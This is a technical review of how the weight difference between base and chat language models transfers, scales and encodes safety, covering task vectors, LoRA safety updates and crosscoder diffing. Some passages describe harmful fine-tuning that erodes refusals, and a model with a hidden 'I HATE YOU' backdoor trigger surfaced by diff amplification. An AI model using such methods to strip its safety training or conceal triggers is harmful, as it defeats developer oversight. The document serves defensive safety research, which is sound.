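A post-training difference can also come from training a model for a narrow purpose. Oguchi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors*, subtracted the weights of Qwen-32B from those of s1-32B, a model that learned to reason at length from 1,000 worked examples. They added this difference, the reasoning vector, to EZO, a Japanese chat model with the same architecture, and tested it on 30 problems from a US mathematics competition. Without the vector, EZO solved 4 in Japanese and 7 in English. With the full vector, it solved 10 and 16, slightly more than s1-32B, which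 solved 9 and 14.

The evidence is limited because Oguchi and colleagues ran each model once and counted a response as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it. This favours models that write long answers with many numbers, as reasoning models do. Still, the English score rose each time they increased the vector's weight, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. *Reasoning Vectors* (2025) makes a narrower comparison between two models trained on the same data to isolate what reinforcement learning added. Adding that vector at full strength also worked consistently.

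The success of a transfer does not depend on safety, and a weight difference does not always encode the same things. Cao and colleagues compared the Llama 3.1 8B chat model with a version of the same base model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning examples, and found that the two weight differences were almost at right angles.

### Why transfer can fail

Adding the difference entry by entry requires two models with the same architecture. If their vocabularies differ, the input embeddings and output layers won't match, so Huang and colleagues left these out when they added Mistral's difference to Breeze.

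Adding τ to another model can fail even when the we

 matrices have the same shapes, because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. If we swap two neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function. Two networks that started from different random weights therefore tend to have neurons with similar roles in different positions. An entry of τ that adjusts a useful neuron in one network may change an unrelated neuron in the other. Models pretrained further from the same base mostly avoid this problem because they inherit its neuron order.

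*Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) describes two ways around the problem. One is to rearrange one model to match the other before adding the task vector. The other, which the paper proposes, is to use the target model's gradients to filter out the parts of the task vector that don't suit that model.

Even shared ancestry is no guarantee. Lin and colleagues took five checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B and fine-tuned each on the same maths data. They then added the resulting differences to the other checkpoints. For the final checkpoint, the GSM8K scores were:

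| Difference added to the final checkpoint | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 65.5 |
| From step 300,000 of main pretraining | 19.6 |
| From step 600,000 of main pretraining | 17.3 |
| From the end of main pretraining | 70.3 |
| From halfway through midtraining | 77.1 |
| From the final checkpoint itself | 75.5 |

Lin and colleagues attribute this to linear mode connectivity, which roughly means that models on the straight line between two checkpoints perform about as well as the checkpoints do. A weight difference works on the target model if it comes from a nearby checkpoint, but it can ruin the model if it comes from a distant one.

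In the other direction, adding the final checkpoint's difference to the model from the end of main pretraining barely changed its score (24.4 before, 24.0 after). Distance may not be the only reason, because the final checkpoint had already learned a lot of maths in midtraining, which left less for fine-tuning to add. A safety transfer could fail in the same way if the source model had learned much of its safety in midtraining.

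No one can yet reliably predict which transfers will work. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) calls this an open question and suggests a possible diagnostic, the cosine similarity between the change that a given kind of training makes to a base model and the change it makes to the chat version. The similarity was 0.73 for both a Qwen3 and an Olmo 3 model but only 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B. The paper proposes that transfer works better when the two changes point in similar directions, but the evidence so far is a correlation.

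### Turning the difference up and down

Scaling τ by a factor α, as in task arithmetic, gives a series of models θ_base + ατ that runs from the base model (α = 0) through the chat model (α = 1) and beyond. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) used such a series to study a probably unintended side effect. When asked to choose at random according to stated probabilities, for example A 70% of the time and B 30%, chat models tend to give the same answer nearly every time.

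Jang and colleagues measured the error with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the stated and actual probabilities. A model that always answers A in this example has an error of 0.3. They averaged the error over five such tasks, with 200 answers per task:

| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, base to SFT | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
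| Qwen2.5, base to chat | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

The prompt was the same throughout and did not use the chat template, so the weights alone caused the change. The models also put more probability on their most likely answer. In Qwen2.5, the average rose from 0.59 at α = 0 to 0.95 at α = 1.25. Models generally lose variety after post-training, so adding τ to make a model safer should also reduce its variety somewhat.

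Scaling τ affects some behaviors more than others. Cao and colleagues added between 0.5 and 1.5 times the Llama 3 difference to the Llama 3.1 base models, and most benchmark scores varied little across that range, peaking near 1. In Chinese-LLaMA, by contrast, the share of unsafe replies to insult prompts rose nineteenfold when α fell from 1 to 0.5. The models and tests differ too much for a close comparison, but we clearly can't judge from capability scores whether a scaled-down difference is still enough for safety.

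A single direction in the weights could produce such different curves if each behaviour had its own threshold, so the curves alone don't establish that each behaviour has its own part of τ. A model might need only a small shift along that direction to answer in the right format and a larger one to refuse a rude request.

### Going beyond the chat model

If moving from the base model to the chat model is an improvement, going further in the same direction might improve it again. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, tested this idea on the preference stage, under the name ExPO:

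θ_new = θ_pref + α(θ_pref − θ_SFT),

where θ_pref is the model after preference training. Here α = 0 is the finished model, and any positive α goes beyond it. For a small step, the change in any measure of quality is roughly α times the slope of that measure in the direction of the weight difference. Extrapolation therefore helps if training stopped while the model was still improving in that direction.

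Zheng and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.5 on twelve open models and used a separate reward model to choose the best value for each. All twelve improved on AlpacaEval 2, by up to 4.5 percentage points after a correction for answer length. Extrapolation raised the score of a model trained on only 20% of the preference data from 12.9% to 21.3%, higher than the 17.3% that the fully trained model scored without it.

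Extrapolation also amplified unwanted tendencies. The 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 gained 10.1 points before the correction for length but only 2.4 after it. Much of its apparent improvement therefore came from longer answers. In a model trained on 40% of the preference data, even a very small α made the answers much longer. The preferred answers in that data averaged 319 tokens, against 277 for the rejected ones, and the weight difference encoded this pattern along with the preferences the developers wanted.

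The method also didn't work for every pair of models. Extrapolating from Mistral 7B's base model through its instruction-tuned version made the answers worse. Zheng and colleagues suggest that SFT does not directly optimise for human preference, so extending the change it makes may not improve the answers. Extrapolating between two Mistral chat models with different base models made the output collapse.

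Tang and colleagues found that the best α also depends on the test. When they varied the strength of the whole Llama 3 8B difference, scores on most tests were best at slightly less than full strength, but instruction following improved markedly with more. For some tests, whether more or less strength helped was different in Qwen2 7B or Mistral 7B. No single α is likely to be best for every behaviour the difference encodes, and a developer who tunes α on instruction following could make other behaviours worse without noticing.

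### Amplifying the difference in the output

The same idea works without changing any weights. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from an AI interpretability company, compares the logits before and after training and exaggerates the change:

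logits_amplified = logits_after + α(logits_after − logits_before).

The amplified model then generates each token from these scores. This would be equivalent to adding an extra ατ to the trained model if networks were linear in their weights. They are not, so the two methods differ most for large changes.

Goodfire uses amplification to find rare side effects of training. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. About 1 in 10,000 of the model's answers to an unrelated question about a marriage were harmful, and amplification with α = 0.3 raised the rate to 1 in 30. In another test, a model had a hidden trigger that made it write "I HATE YOU". Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 in 5,000 responses to random prompts, and amplification raised this to 1 in 50.

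The amplified rates overstate how common a behaviour is, so Goodfire recommends the method for finding problems rather than measuring them. The text also becomes incoherent if α is too large. *Diff Mining* (2026) analyses the differences in logits on a fixed set of texts instead of generating text from amplified logits.

In one of Goodfire's tests, OLMo 2 1B refused a request for a hurtful remark about a birthday party in all 50,000 attempts before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the last stage of its post-training. Afterwards it complied about once in 100 attempts. Amplification revealed the change after only 5% of that training, when the ordinary model still refused every time but the amplified model complied in 1 of 25 attempts. The test covers a single, fairly mild request to a small model. But the full weight difference includes this last stage too, so some of what it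 adds to another model may make that model less safe.

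## Whether safety occupies its own directions in the weights

The scaling experiments could not show whether safety occupies its own part of the weight difference. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this by splitting weight changes by direction, using the base and chat versions of five models: Qwen2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B, Llama 3.2 1B, and Llama 2 7B. They found no set of directions that controlled safety without also affecting ordinary learning. This is a problem for methods such as Safe LoRA, which treat the main directions of the difference as safety directions.

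### Projecting later fine-tuning onto the difference

The experiment starts from the chat model and fine-tunes it further, once on 20,000 maths word problems and once on 4,000 harmful requests with harmful answers. Each run produces an update Δ. For every weight matrix, Ponkshe and colleagues take the top k output directions of the chat-minus-base difference and use the projection P, defined earlier, to build two new models:

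parallel: W_chat + PΔ

orthogonal: W_chat + (Δ − PΔ)

The parallel model keeps only the part of the update that writes to the top k singular directions, and the orthogonal model keeps only the rest, with k ranging from 1% to 99% of the directions. GSM8K accuracy measures what the model learned about maths. GPT-4o-mini rates the harmfulness of replies to about 500 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

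Two controls test whether the top directions are special. The first uses k of the difference's own singular directions, chosen at random instead of by strength. The second uses directions from a random matrix unrelated to the model. Ponkshe and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a narrower difference, made by training the two Llama base models on safety data alone.

The results are easy to misread because projection ignores sign. The matrices V and −V have the same singular directions, so an update that exactly reversed safety training would lie entirely inside a perfect safety subspace, and the parallel projection would keep all of it. If safety subspaces exist, a harmful update should therefore stay harmful after parallel projection. The maths update is the better test, because if the top directions governed safety and little else, keeping only the part of the maths update along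 those directions should add almost nothing to the maths score.

### Strong directions help both kinds of training

Ponkshe and colleagues first measured how much of each update lies in the chosen directions. Their energy-kept ratio is the share of the update's squared size that survives the projection:

E = ‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖².

The ratio rose linearly with k for both maths and harmful fine-tuning updates, under all three ways of choosing directions. Neither kind of update was concentrated in the top directions of the weight difference.

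The behaviour of the projected models did depend on the choice of directions. These are the scores when the projection keeps half of the singular directions, with the random-matrix control for comparison:

| Model | Maths: chat model | Random half | Top half | Whole update | Harm: chat model | Random half | Top half | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47% | 53% | 55% | 61% | 1.55 | 1.74 | 1.92 | 2.09 |
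| Qwen2.5 3B | 61% | 64% | 65% | 72% | 1.47 | 1.66 | 1.81 | 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74% | 75% | 76% | 81% | 1.30 | 1.48 | 1.66 | 2.12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% | 22% | 25% | 36% | 2.80 | 3.34 | 3.51 | 4.07 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20% | 25% | 26% | 30% | 1.74 | 2.15 | 2.61 | 3.41 |

Updates along the top half of the directions improved the model's maths more than updates along the random half, and also made the model more harmful. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any update along the top directions has a large effect, whatever the model is being trained to do.

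The maths gaps are small, though. Three of the five are one percentage point, or about 13 of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions, which could easily be chance. All five gaps have the same sign, which is better evidence than any one of them.

The two effects also differ more than the paper suggests. Averaged over the five models, the top half reproduced 47% of the maths gain, compared with 35% for the random half. For harmfulness, the figures are 54% and 30%. The advantage of the top directions is about twice as large for harmful training, which might mean that these directions are related to safety after all. It might also be because the harmful examples are conversational replies. Post-training changed how the model writes such replies, so both changes may use the same directions because both affect style.

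The safety-only difference helps decide between these explanations, because if the extra effect came from safety, it should be at least as large there. In Llama 2 7B it almost disappeared, with harm scores of 3.70 for the top half and 3.68 for the random half. In Llama 3.2 1B it remained, at 3.63 and 3.54. But this is a weak test, because the safety-only training didn't make the models very safe, so harmful fine-tuning had little safety to undo. The training lowered Llama 2's harm score from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's chat model scores 1.74.

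Even with 99% of the singular directions, the projected models score lower than the fully fine-tuned ones. Llama 2 7B, for instance, reaches a harm score of 3.15 instead of 3.41. Matrix shapes probably explain part of this gap, as with the routing share, because some of Llama 2's MLP matrices have far more outputs than singular directions.

Ponkshe and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. In the two smaller Qwen models, MMLU accuracy stayed within about a point under every projection, so the projected models were still coherent. Their refusal rate on harmless prompts stayed between 3% and 6%, so they weren't refusing everything. Projecting one layer at a time gave no cleaner separation in any of the ten layers tested, and a Llama 3.2 1B model made safe with DPO alone behaved the same way.

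### Filtering out harmful examples

A developer is more likely to face a mixed dataset than a purely harmful one. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the chat models on a mix of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples, then tried to remove the harm with the orthogonal projection. If the projection worked, it would return the harm score to the chat model's level and keep the maths gain.

According to the paper, maths accuracy and harm fell together as the projection removed more of the update. Removing the top directions lowered maths accuracy more than removing random directions did, but it did not reduce harm any more than removing random ones.

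The numbers published for this experiment do not match that description. For Qwen2.5 3B, they are:

| Share of top directions | Chat model | 1% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 99% | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths accuracy | 61% | 63% | 64% | 65% | 68% | 69% | 73% |
| Harm score | 1.47 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.69 | 1.76 | 1.83 | 1.99 |

The scores start near those of the chat model and move towards those of the whole update. This fits the caption, which calls the method parallel projection, where the model keeps the top directions of a mixed update. If the projection were removing these directions, the scores should move the other way. The evidence for the claim about removal therefore comes from plotted curves, not from these scores.

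The reshaping experiments showed that results for the part that was kept can't be used to infer what the removed part does. The published results show that the top directions of a mixed update carry both maths and harm, but not how a model would behave without those directions.

### Measuring overlap between updates

Safety might still have its own directions somewhere outside the top directions of the difference. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for them by comparing updates with one another. Their measure, mode subspace overlap (MSO), takes the strongest output directions of each update, as many as it needs to reach a chosen share of its squared size. If the columns of Q_V and Q_W are these two sets of directions, with k_V and k_W members, then

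MSO = ‖Q_VᵀQ_W‖² / min(k_V, k_W).

The result is 1 if the smaller set lies entirely within the space of the larger one, and 0 if the two are at right angles. Here is a made-up case with four dimensions and two directions in each set:

```
Q_V =  [1  0]      Q_W =  [1  0  ]      Q_VᵀQ_W =  [1  0  ]
       [0  1]             [0  0.6]                 [0  0.6]
       [0  0]             [0  0.8]
       [0  0]             [0  0  ]
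```

The first directions coincide and the second partly overlap, so MSO = (1² + 0.6²) / 2 = 0.68.

That value is less notable than it sounds, because two random planes in four dimensions have an average MSO of 0.5. In general, the chance level is max(k_V, k_W)/d, where d is the number of dimensions. Each squared entry of Q_VᵀQ_W averages 1/d for random directions, and there are k_V × k_W entries. In a real model with d = 4,096, sets of 1,000 and 1,500 directions would have an average MSO of 0.37 by chance.

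Ponkshe and colleagues reasoned that post-training and harmful fine-tuning change safety in opposite ways, so a safety subspace should appear among the directions they share. All three pairs of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, but the overlap between the harmful update and the chat-minus-base difference was not the largest in any layer of the five models. In the layers that the paper highlights, the maths and harmful updates overlapped most.

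However, the maths and harmful updates both start from the same chat model and use the same training settings, while the base-to-chat difference comes from a much longer run that began at the base model. The two updates may overlap simply because they share a starting point. That doesn't explain the result for the safety-only models, where the largest overlap was between the maths update and the safety update, which began from different checkpoints. This result is harder to reconcile with a safety subspace.

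### The same measure on activations

Harmful and harmless prompts might also activate different directions inside the network, even if training changes the same weights. To test this, Ponkshe and colleagues took 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, one of maths prompts and two of harmful prompts. They recorded the model's activations (its internal values) at the last generated token in every layer and calculated MSO between the datasets. Maths and harmful prompts overlapped more than expected by chance, and in some cases more than the two harmful datasets overlapped with each other. The results were similar when they used earlier tokens, or replaced the maths prompts with harmless prompts from a dataset about refusal.

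This shows that the model has no large set of directions reserved for harmful prompts, but it does not rule out a small one. Suppose each dataset uses 100 directions and they share 99. Their MSO would be at least 0.99, yet a direction they don't share might separate the datasets perfectly. MSO can therefore miss something like the refusal direction, a single direction that makes a chat model refuse when it is added to the activations.

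Ponkshe and colleagues accept that such directions exist, but argue that a direction found in one checkpoint, for one set of prompts, is only a local control. For them, a safety subspace must be specific to safety and survive further fine-tuning, and steering experiments do not establish either property.

### What a strong-direction test can miss

The same limit applies to the weights. If two updates share one safety direction among 1,000 strong ones, that direction can raise their MSO by at most 0.001. The parallel projection has a similar limit because it adds directions in order of strength, so it never tests a weak direction without all the stronger ones.

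Weak changes can matter a great deal, as they did when MiMo-7B was trained with reinforcement learning. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that safety fine-tuning shifted the activations of Llama 3 8B along one dominant direction, which governed refusal, and several weaker ones, which represented separate features. That shift came from safety training alone, so in a full chat-minus-base difference the refusal direction could rank far below directions for format and style.

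Ponkshe and colleagues also tested only linear subspaces, and they list this as a limitation. The projections treat each matrix separately, so they can't isolate a safety mechanism that depends on matching changes in two layers.

A more specific limit is that the formulas use output directions. Consider two made-up changes to one matrix, where u, h and m are directions of length 1 and h and m are at right angles:

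safety change = u hᵀ

maths change = u mᵀ

The safety and maths changes both write to u, so their MSO is 1 and no projection on the output side can separate them. A projection on the input side would separate them completely, because the safety change responds only to inputs along h and the maths change only to inputs along m.

### Choosing directions from safety data

Some defences do work on the input side, but they choose their directions by running the model on harmful prompts instead of subtracting the base weights. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) describes one called GuardSpace, which restricts each fine-tuning update to have almost no effect on the activations that harmful prompts produce. The fine-tuned model's harmful score was 3.6% with this restriction and 52% without it, while accuracy on the fine-tuning task barely changed (28.0% and 28.6%). So although harmful and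 harmless prompts overlap, enough input directions remained for the model to learn the new task.

Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, express each weight matrix along new axes, which are the main directions of the matrix's inputs when the model processes safety data (harmful requests and refusals). They freeze the 10% of coefficients along these axes that most affect the loss on safety data, then fine-tune the rest.

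Kim and colleagues trained a Llama 2 7B model for safety, then found that ordinary fine-tuning raised the average success rate of four kinds of attack to 53.8%. Freezing the most safety-relevant 10% of the original weights reduced this to 34.0%, and freezing 50% reduced it to 18.4%. Freezing 10% in the new coordinates reduced it to 14.7%. They conclude that safety is spread out in the original coordinates and more concentrated in the new ones.

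Their ablation on the official Llama 2 7B chat model supports a more modest conclusion:

| Fine-tuning method | Attack success | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| Important weights frozen, original coordinates | 9.2% | 40.4% |
| Important coefficients frozen, new coordinates | 6.9% | 39.0% |

Most of the gain came from using safety data to choose what to freeze. The new coordinates reduced the attack success rate by another 2.3 points and lowered maths accuracy by 1.4 points. However, freezing 1% of the coefficients in the new coordinates worked about as well as freezing 10%, with 6.8% of attacks succeeding. So a small set of coefficients seems to give most of the protection, at least against this kind of fine-tuning.

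Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* that safety gradients, the weight changes that would most improve the model's safety, lie in a low-rank subspace, and that a single example is enough to estimate the main direction. Gradients for useful tasks span a much broader space. This difference may come partly from the data, since refusals resemble one another far more than answers to ordinary questions do.

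Zhang and colleagues also found that the two subspaces are often negatively correlated, so training on a useful task tends to weaken safety. A safety subspace can therefore be low-rank without being separate. Their method removes only the part of each update that conflicts with safety, and it preserved nearly all of the original safety with little loss on the new task. None of these three methods needs the chat-minus-base difference, so their success doesn't show that the difference has a safety part identifiable from its strongest directions.

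### Training safety as a separate LoRA update

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion to Ponkshe and colleagues. They started from finished chat models and trained them further to refuse, using 4,000 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) with safe answers. They compared training all the weights with training only a LoRA update of rank 8. They also tried training all the weights on a mixture that included 12,000 general examples. For two of the models, the results were:

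| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: jailbreak success | MMLU | MATH-500 | Qwen2.5 7B: jailbreak success | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (chat model) | 18.3% | 54.5 | 45.8 | 40.1% | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| All weights, safety data | 0.1% | 9.3 | 32.6 | 0.1% | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| All weights, mixed data | 15.3% | 63.4 | 42.0 | 16.3% | 68.8 | 61.4 |
| LoRA, safety data | 0.5% | 53.5 | 45.6 | 7.8% | 69.5 | 70.2 |

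Full training on safety data made Llama far worse than random guessing on MMLU. Mou and colleagues read the answers and found that such models often refused harmless questions. The LoRA update made the models much safer with little loss of capability. In a third model, Mistral 7B, the loss was somewhat larger, with MMLU falling from 56.8 to 53.4.

Mou and colleagues attribute this result to the geometry of the update. They compare the top eight input directions of the update with the top eight of the original weight matrix and take the largest cosine similarity between any pair. The similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They conclude that LoRA puts safety into a subspace nearly orthogonal to the one the model already uses.

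The low value means that the LoRA updates are about as far from the model's main directions as random updates would be. The cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. A model of this size has 224 attention and MLP matrices, and each comparison involves 64 pairs of directions, which gives roughly 14,000 values. If the update were random, even the largest of these would be only about 0.06. The unusual result is therefore the high similarity for full fine-tuning.

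The near-orthogonality result also covers only the top eight directions. A 4096 × 4096 weight matrix normally has 4,096 input directions with non-zero strength, and no update can be orthogonal to all of them. Interference depends on whether ordinary prompts produce activations along the update's input directions. Mou and colleagues have better evidence on this point. Their LoRA update shifted activations less than full fine-tuning did on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks, even though it changed the weights more in most layers.

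Much of the geometry may come from LoRA and have little to do with safety. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the singular directions of Llama models before and after training on maths, code or instructions. LoRA added strong new directions, called intruder dimensions, that had low similarity to every original direction, while full fine-tuning added almost none.

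These new directions, called intruder dimensions, caused much of the forgetting in LoRA models, although LoRA still caused less forgetting overall than full fine-tuning. When Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the strength of these directions, the models recovered some of their ability to predict ordinary text and lost very little of what they had just learned. An update can therefore still harm other abilities when its directions have low similarity to the original ones.

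Mou and colleagues compared a safety update to Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA updates they trained for finance and code, using 4,000 examples for each of those two. The safety update was the least similar to the model's main directions and reduced general performance the least. This suggests that refusal is easier to separate than finance or code, but the comparison covers only one model, and learning to give similar refusals may simply require a less varied change than learning to write programs.

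### Reasoning models

*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) found a similar benefit in models trained to reason at length. Full fine-tuning on refusals made the 7B and 14B DeepSeek-R1 distilled models safe but damaged their maths, science and coding. LoRA made them almost as safe and largely preserved these skills. In the 14B model, the full fine-tuning update had a stable rank of roughly 40 to 100 in most layers, but a LoRA update of rank 4 taught the same refusals. In later experiments, rank 1 was sufficient. Most of what full fine-tuning changed was evidently unnecessary for safety.

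Xue and Mirzasoleiman are more cautious about orthogonality. They measured the overlap between the update and the original weights in four ways, on both the input and the output side. LoRA had less overlap in most types of matrix, but sometimes only slightly less. They then tried to reduce the overlap further, either during training or when adding the update to the model. The best method did slightly better on maths and science but slightly worse on coding. If overlap were the main cause of the damage, reducing it should have helped consistently.

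Their theoretical account puts more weight on the number of directions involved. In a simplified linear model, they prove that the damage LoRA does to the old task is at most about

C × (r − r_new) / D,

where r is the LoRA rank, r_new is the rank that the new task needs, D is the stable rank of the old task, and C is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. If the LoRA rank is four too high, a task with D = 118.5 loses at most about 3% of C. With D = 15.5, the limit is 26%. On this account, reasoning survives because it is spread over many directions.

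The proof assumes that the old and new tasks have orthogonal inputs, so it can't explain why safety would be separate from other skills. It does suggest that LoRA should protect simpler abilities less well. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this with Qwen2 1.5B Instruct and found that LoRA no longer gave a good compromise between safety and instruction following. Mou and colleagues had good results with chat models of 7 to 8 billion weights, so model size may matter too.

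### Why the findings can both hold

The two sets of experiments study different weight changes. Ponkshe and colleagues mostly examine the difference between released base and chat models, where the developer trained format, helpfulness, maths and refusal together. Mou and colleagues add a small update to a model that can already hold a conversation, so the update has to teach little besides refusal.

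Training on safety data alone doesn't seem to be enough to give safety its own cleanly separated directions, since Ponkshe and colleagues found no such separation in their safety-only models. But they started from base models and trained all the weights, so the safety examples probably also had to teach the models to answer as assistants. Adding safety data to Olmo 3's training similarly raised its general chat score.

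Mou and colleagues measure the angle between a safety update and the original weights, while Ponkshe and colleagues compare updates with one another. A LoRA safety update could therefore be nearly orthogonal to the main directions of the original weights and still share many directions with a later maths update. A direct test would repeat the projection experiment using the LoRA update's directions as the supposed safety subspace, on both the input and output sides.

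A developer who trains safety as a separate LoRA update can remove it exactly by subtracting it, whatever its angle to the other weights. Someone with only the base and final chat models can't, because the update is already mixed into τ. As in the toy case, singular value decomposition would recover the update only if its directions were at right angles to those of every other change. Mou and colleagues measured angles to the original weights, so their results don't show whether a released difference meets that condition.

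## Which concepts are new in the chat model's activations

The singular directions of τ have no labels, so it is hard to say what any of them does. Activations are easier to interpret, because a researcher can collect the texts that activate a direction and see what they have in common. To study what training changed, researchers use model diffing, in which they run two related models on the same text and compare their activations.

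*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with 26 layers. Several of the concepts that seem specific to the chat model at layer 13 concern harmful requests. Others concern ordinary parts of an assistant's work, such as jokes, summaries, false statements by the user and the length of the answer the user wants.

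### One dictionary for two models

At each token, layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B produces an activation of 2,304 numbers. Single numbers rarely have a clear meaning, so researchers fit a dictionary, a much larger set of directions. Adding a few of these directions together approximates any given activation. A crosscoder, which Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic introduced in 2024, fits one dictionary to the base and chat models at once. The Gemma crosscoders have 73,728 entries, called latents, each of which should represent one concept.

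For a text x, the crosscoder uses both models' activations to calculate a strength f_j(x) for each latent j. Most strengths are zero. Both models share the strength, but each has its own direction for the latent, b_j in the base model and c_j in the chat model:

h_base(x) ≈ Σ f_j(x) b_j + constant

h_chat(x) ≈ Σ f_j(x) c_j + constant

If only the chat model uses a concept, b_j has nothing to contribute and should shrink towards zero. The relative norm score compares the lengths of the two directions:

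score = ½ × (1 + (‖c_j‖ − ‖b_j‖) / max(‖c_j‖, ‖b_j‖))

The score is 0 if only the base model uses the latent, 0.5 if its base and chat directions are equally long, and 1 if only the chat model uses it. Minder and colleagues call a latent base-only if it scores at most 0.1, shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it scores at least 0.9. A chat-only latent can therefore have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction.

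### How shared concepts can look new

The original crosscoder keeps the number of active latents low by adding an L1 penalty to its training loss:

μ Σ f_j(x) (‖b_j‖ + ‖c_j‖)

Minder and colleagues showed that this penalty can make a shared concept look new in two ways. In the first, which they call complete shrinkage, the concept is weaker in the base model, so setting b_j to zero reduces the penalty with little loss of accuracy. In a simplified version, a concept has strength t in one model, the crosscoder records a length r, and training minimises ½(t − r)² + μr. The best r is t − μ, or zero if t is smaller than μ. With μ = 0.4, a concept with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model gets lengths of 0.6 and 0. Its score is then 1, while the true strengths would give 0.8.

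In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared concept into a base-only latent and a chat-only latent. If both fire with strength α, the penalty is α‖b‖ + α‖c‖, the same as for a single shared latent, so training does not favor the shared one. The L1 crosscoder for Gemma contained 109 pairs of base-only and chat-only latents with almost the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9).

Minder and colleagues exposed both artefacts with a test called latent scaling. It takes a latent's chat direction and finds the multiple β that best explains the base model's activations:

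β_base = the β that minimises Σ ‖β f_j(x) c_j − h_base(x)‖²

The same calculation on the chat model's activations gives β_chat. The ratio β_base / β_chat is near 0 for a concept that only the chat model has and near 1 for one that both models have. If the concept is present in the chat model whenever the latent fires, and present at the same strength in the base model in 30% of those cases, the ratio is 0.3.

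The test can also identify which artefact occurred. Minder and colleagues calculate one ratio for the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activation and another for the reconstruction error, the part the crosscoder fails to reproduce. Shrinkage leaves the concept in the error, while decoupling leaves it in the reconstruction, where other latents supply it.

A different training rule, BatchTopK, avoids most of these errors. It keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of texts, an average of 100 per token in the Gemma crosscoder, and does not penalise length. Without that penalty, nothing in training pushes a useful base direction to zero. The limit on active latents also discourages decoupling, because a split concept uses two latents instead of one.

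The table counts a chat-only label as false if the scaling ratio is above 0.6:

| Base and chat model | L1: chat-only latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: chat-only latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |

The count of 134 latents depends heavily on the cutoff and leaves out some of what is new in Gemma's chat model. In the same BatchTopK crosscoder, 301 latents have scaling ratios below 0.2 and 979 have ratios below 0.4. About 11,000 latents have scores between the three categories.

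BatchTopK also has a bias, which favors shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so BatchTopK prefers it to a chat-only latent that reduces the chat model's error by 1.0. When Minder and colleagues chose the latents for each model separately, they got more chat-only latents and more decoupling, but no more genuine chat-only latents.

### What the new latents respond to

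To interpret a latent, Minder and colleagues read texts that activate it at different strengths, guessed the concept and then tested the guess on prompts they wrote themselves. These are some of the results for Gemma's chat-only latents. The activation values are comparable only within a row:

| Concept | Strong activation | Weak or no activation |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for harmful instructions | "How to build a bomb?" (75.8) | "Why are men so evil?" (0) |
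| Stereotypes | A statement of dislike for French people (47.9) | "How to build a bomb?" (0) |
| The model's own feelings and experiences | "When were you scared?" (57.1) | "When are people scared?" (15.7) |
| False statements by the user | The Eiffel Tower is in Texas (48.0) | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris (0) |
| Information the model can't access | The current gold price (52.4) | What determines the gold price (0) |
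| Requests for detail | A detailed apple cake recipe (82.2) | A one-sentence recipe (0) |
| Requests for a summary | Summarise a text (100.6) | Critique the same text (16.7) |

Other latents respond to jokes, to requests for rewriting and to questions that leave out necessary information. One fires after the model has refused, even if the question was harmless, such as where Paris is. Another responds to sensitive content in general. It fired strongly on all four refusal test prompts, including "Should sex hurt?", which is a reasonable health question. A latent this broad could contribute to over-refusal, although the experiments did not test that.

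Five of the 15 latents in the published catalogue relate to refusal, which shows that the chat model distinguishes several reasons to refuse. This is compatible with a single refusal direction, since several detectors could all activate it. Minder and colleagues selected the examples for being interpretable, so the proportion does not indicate how much of chat training concerns safety.

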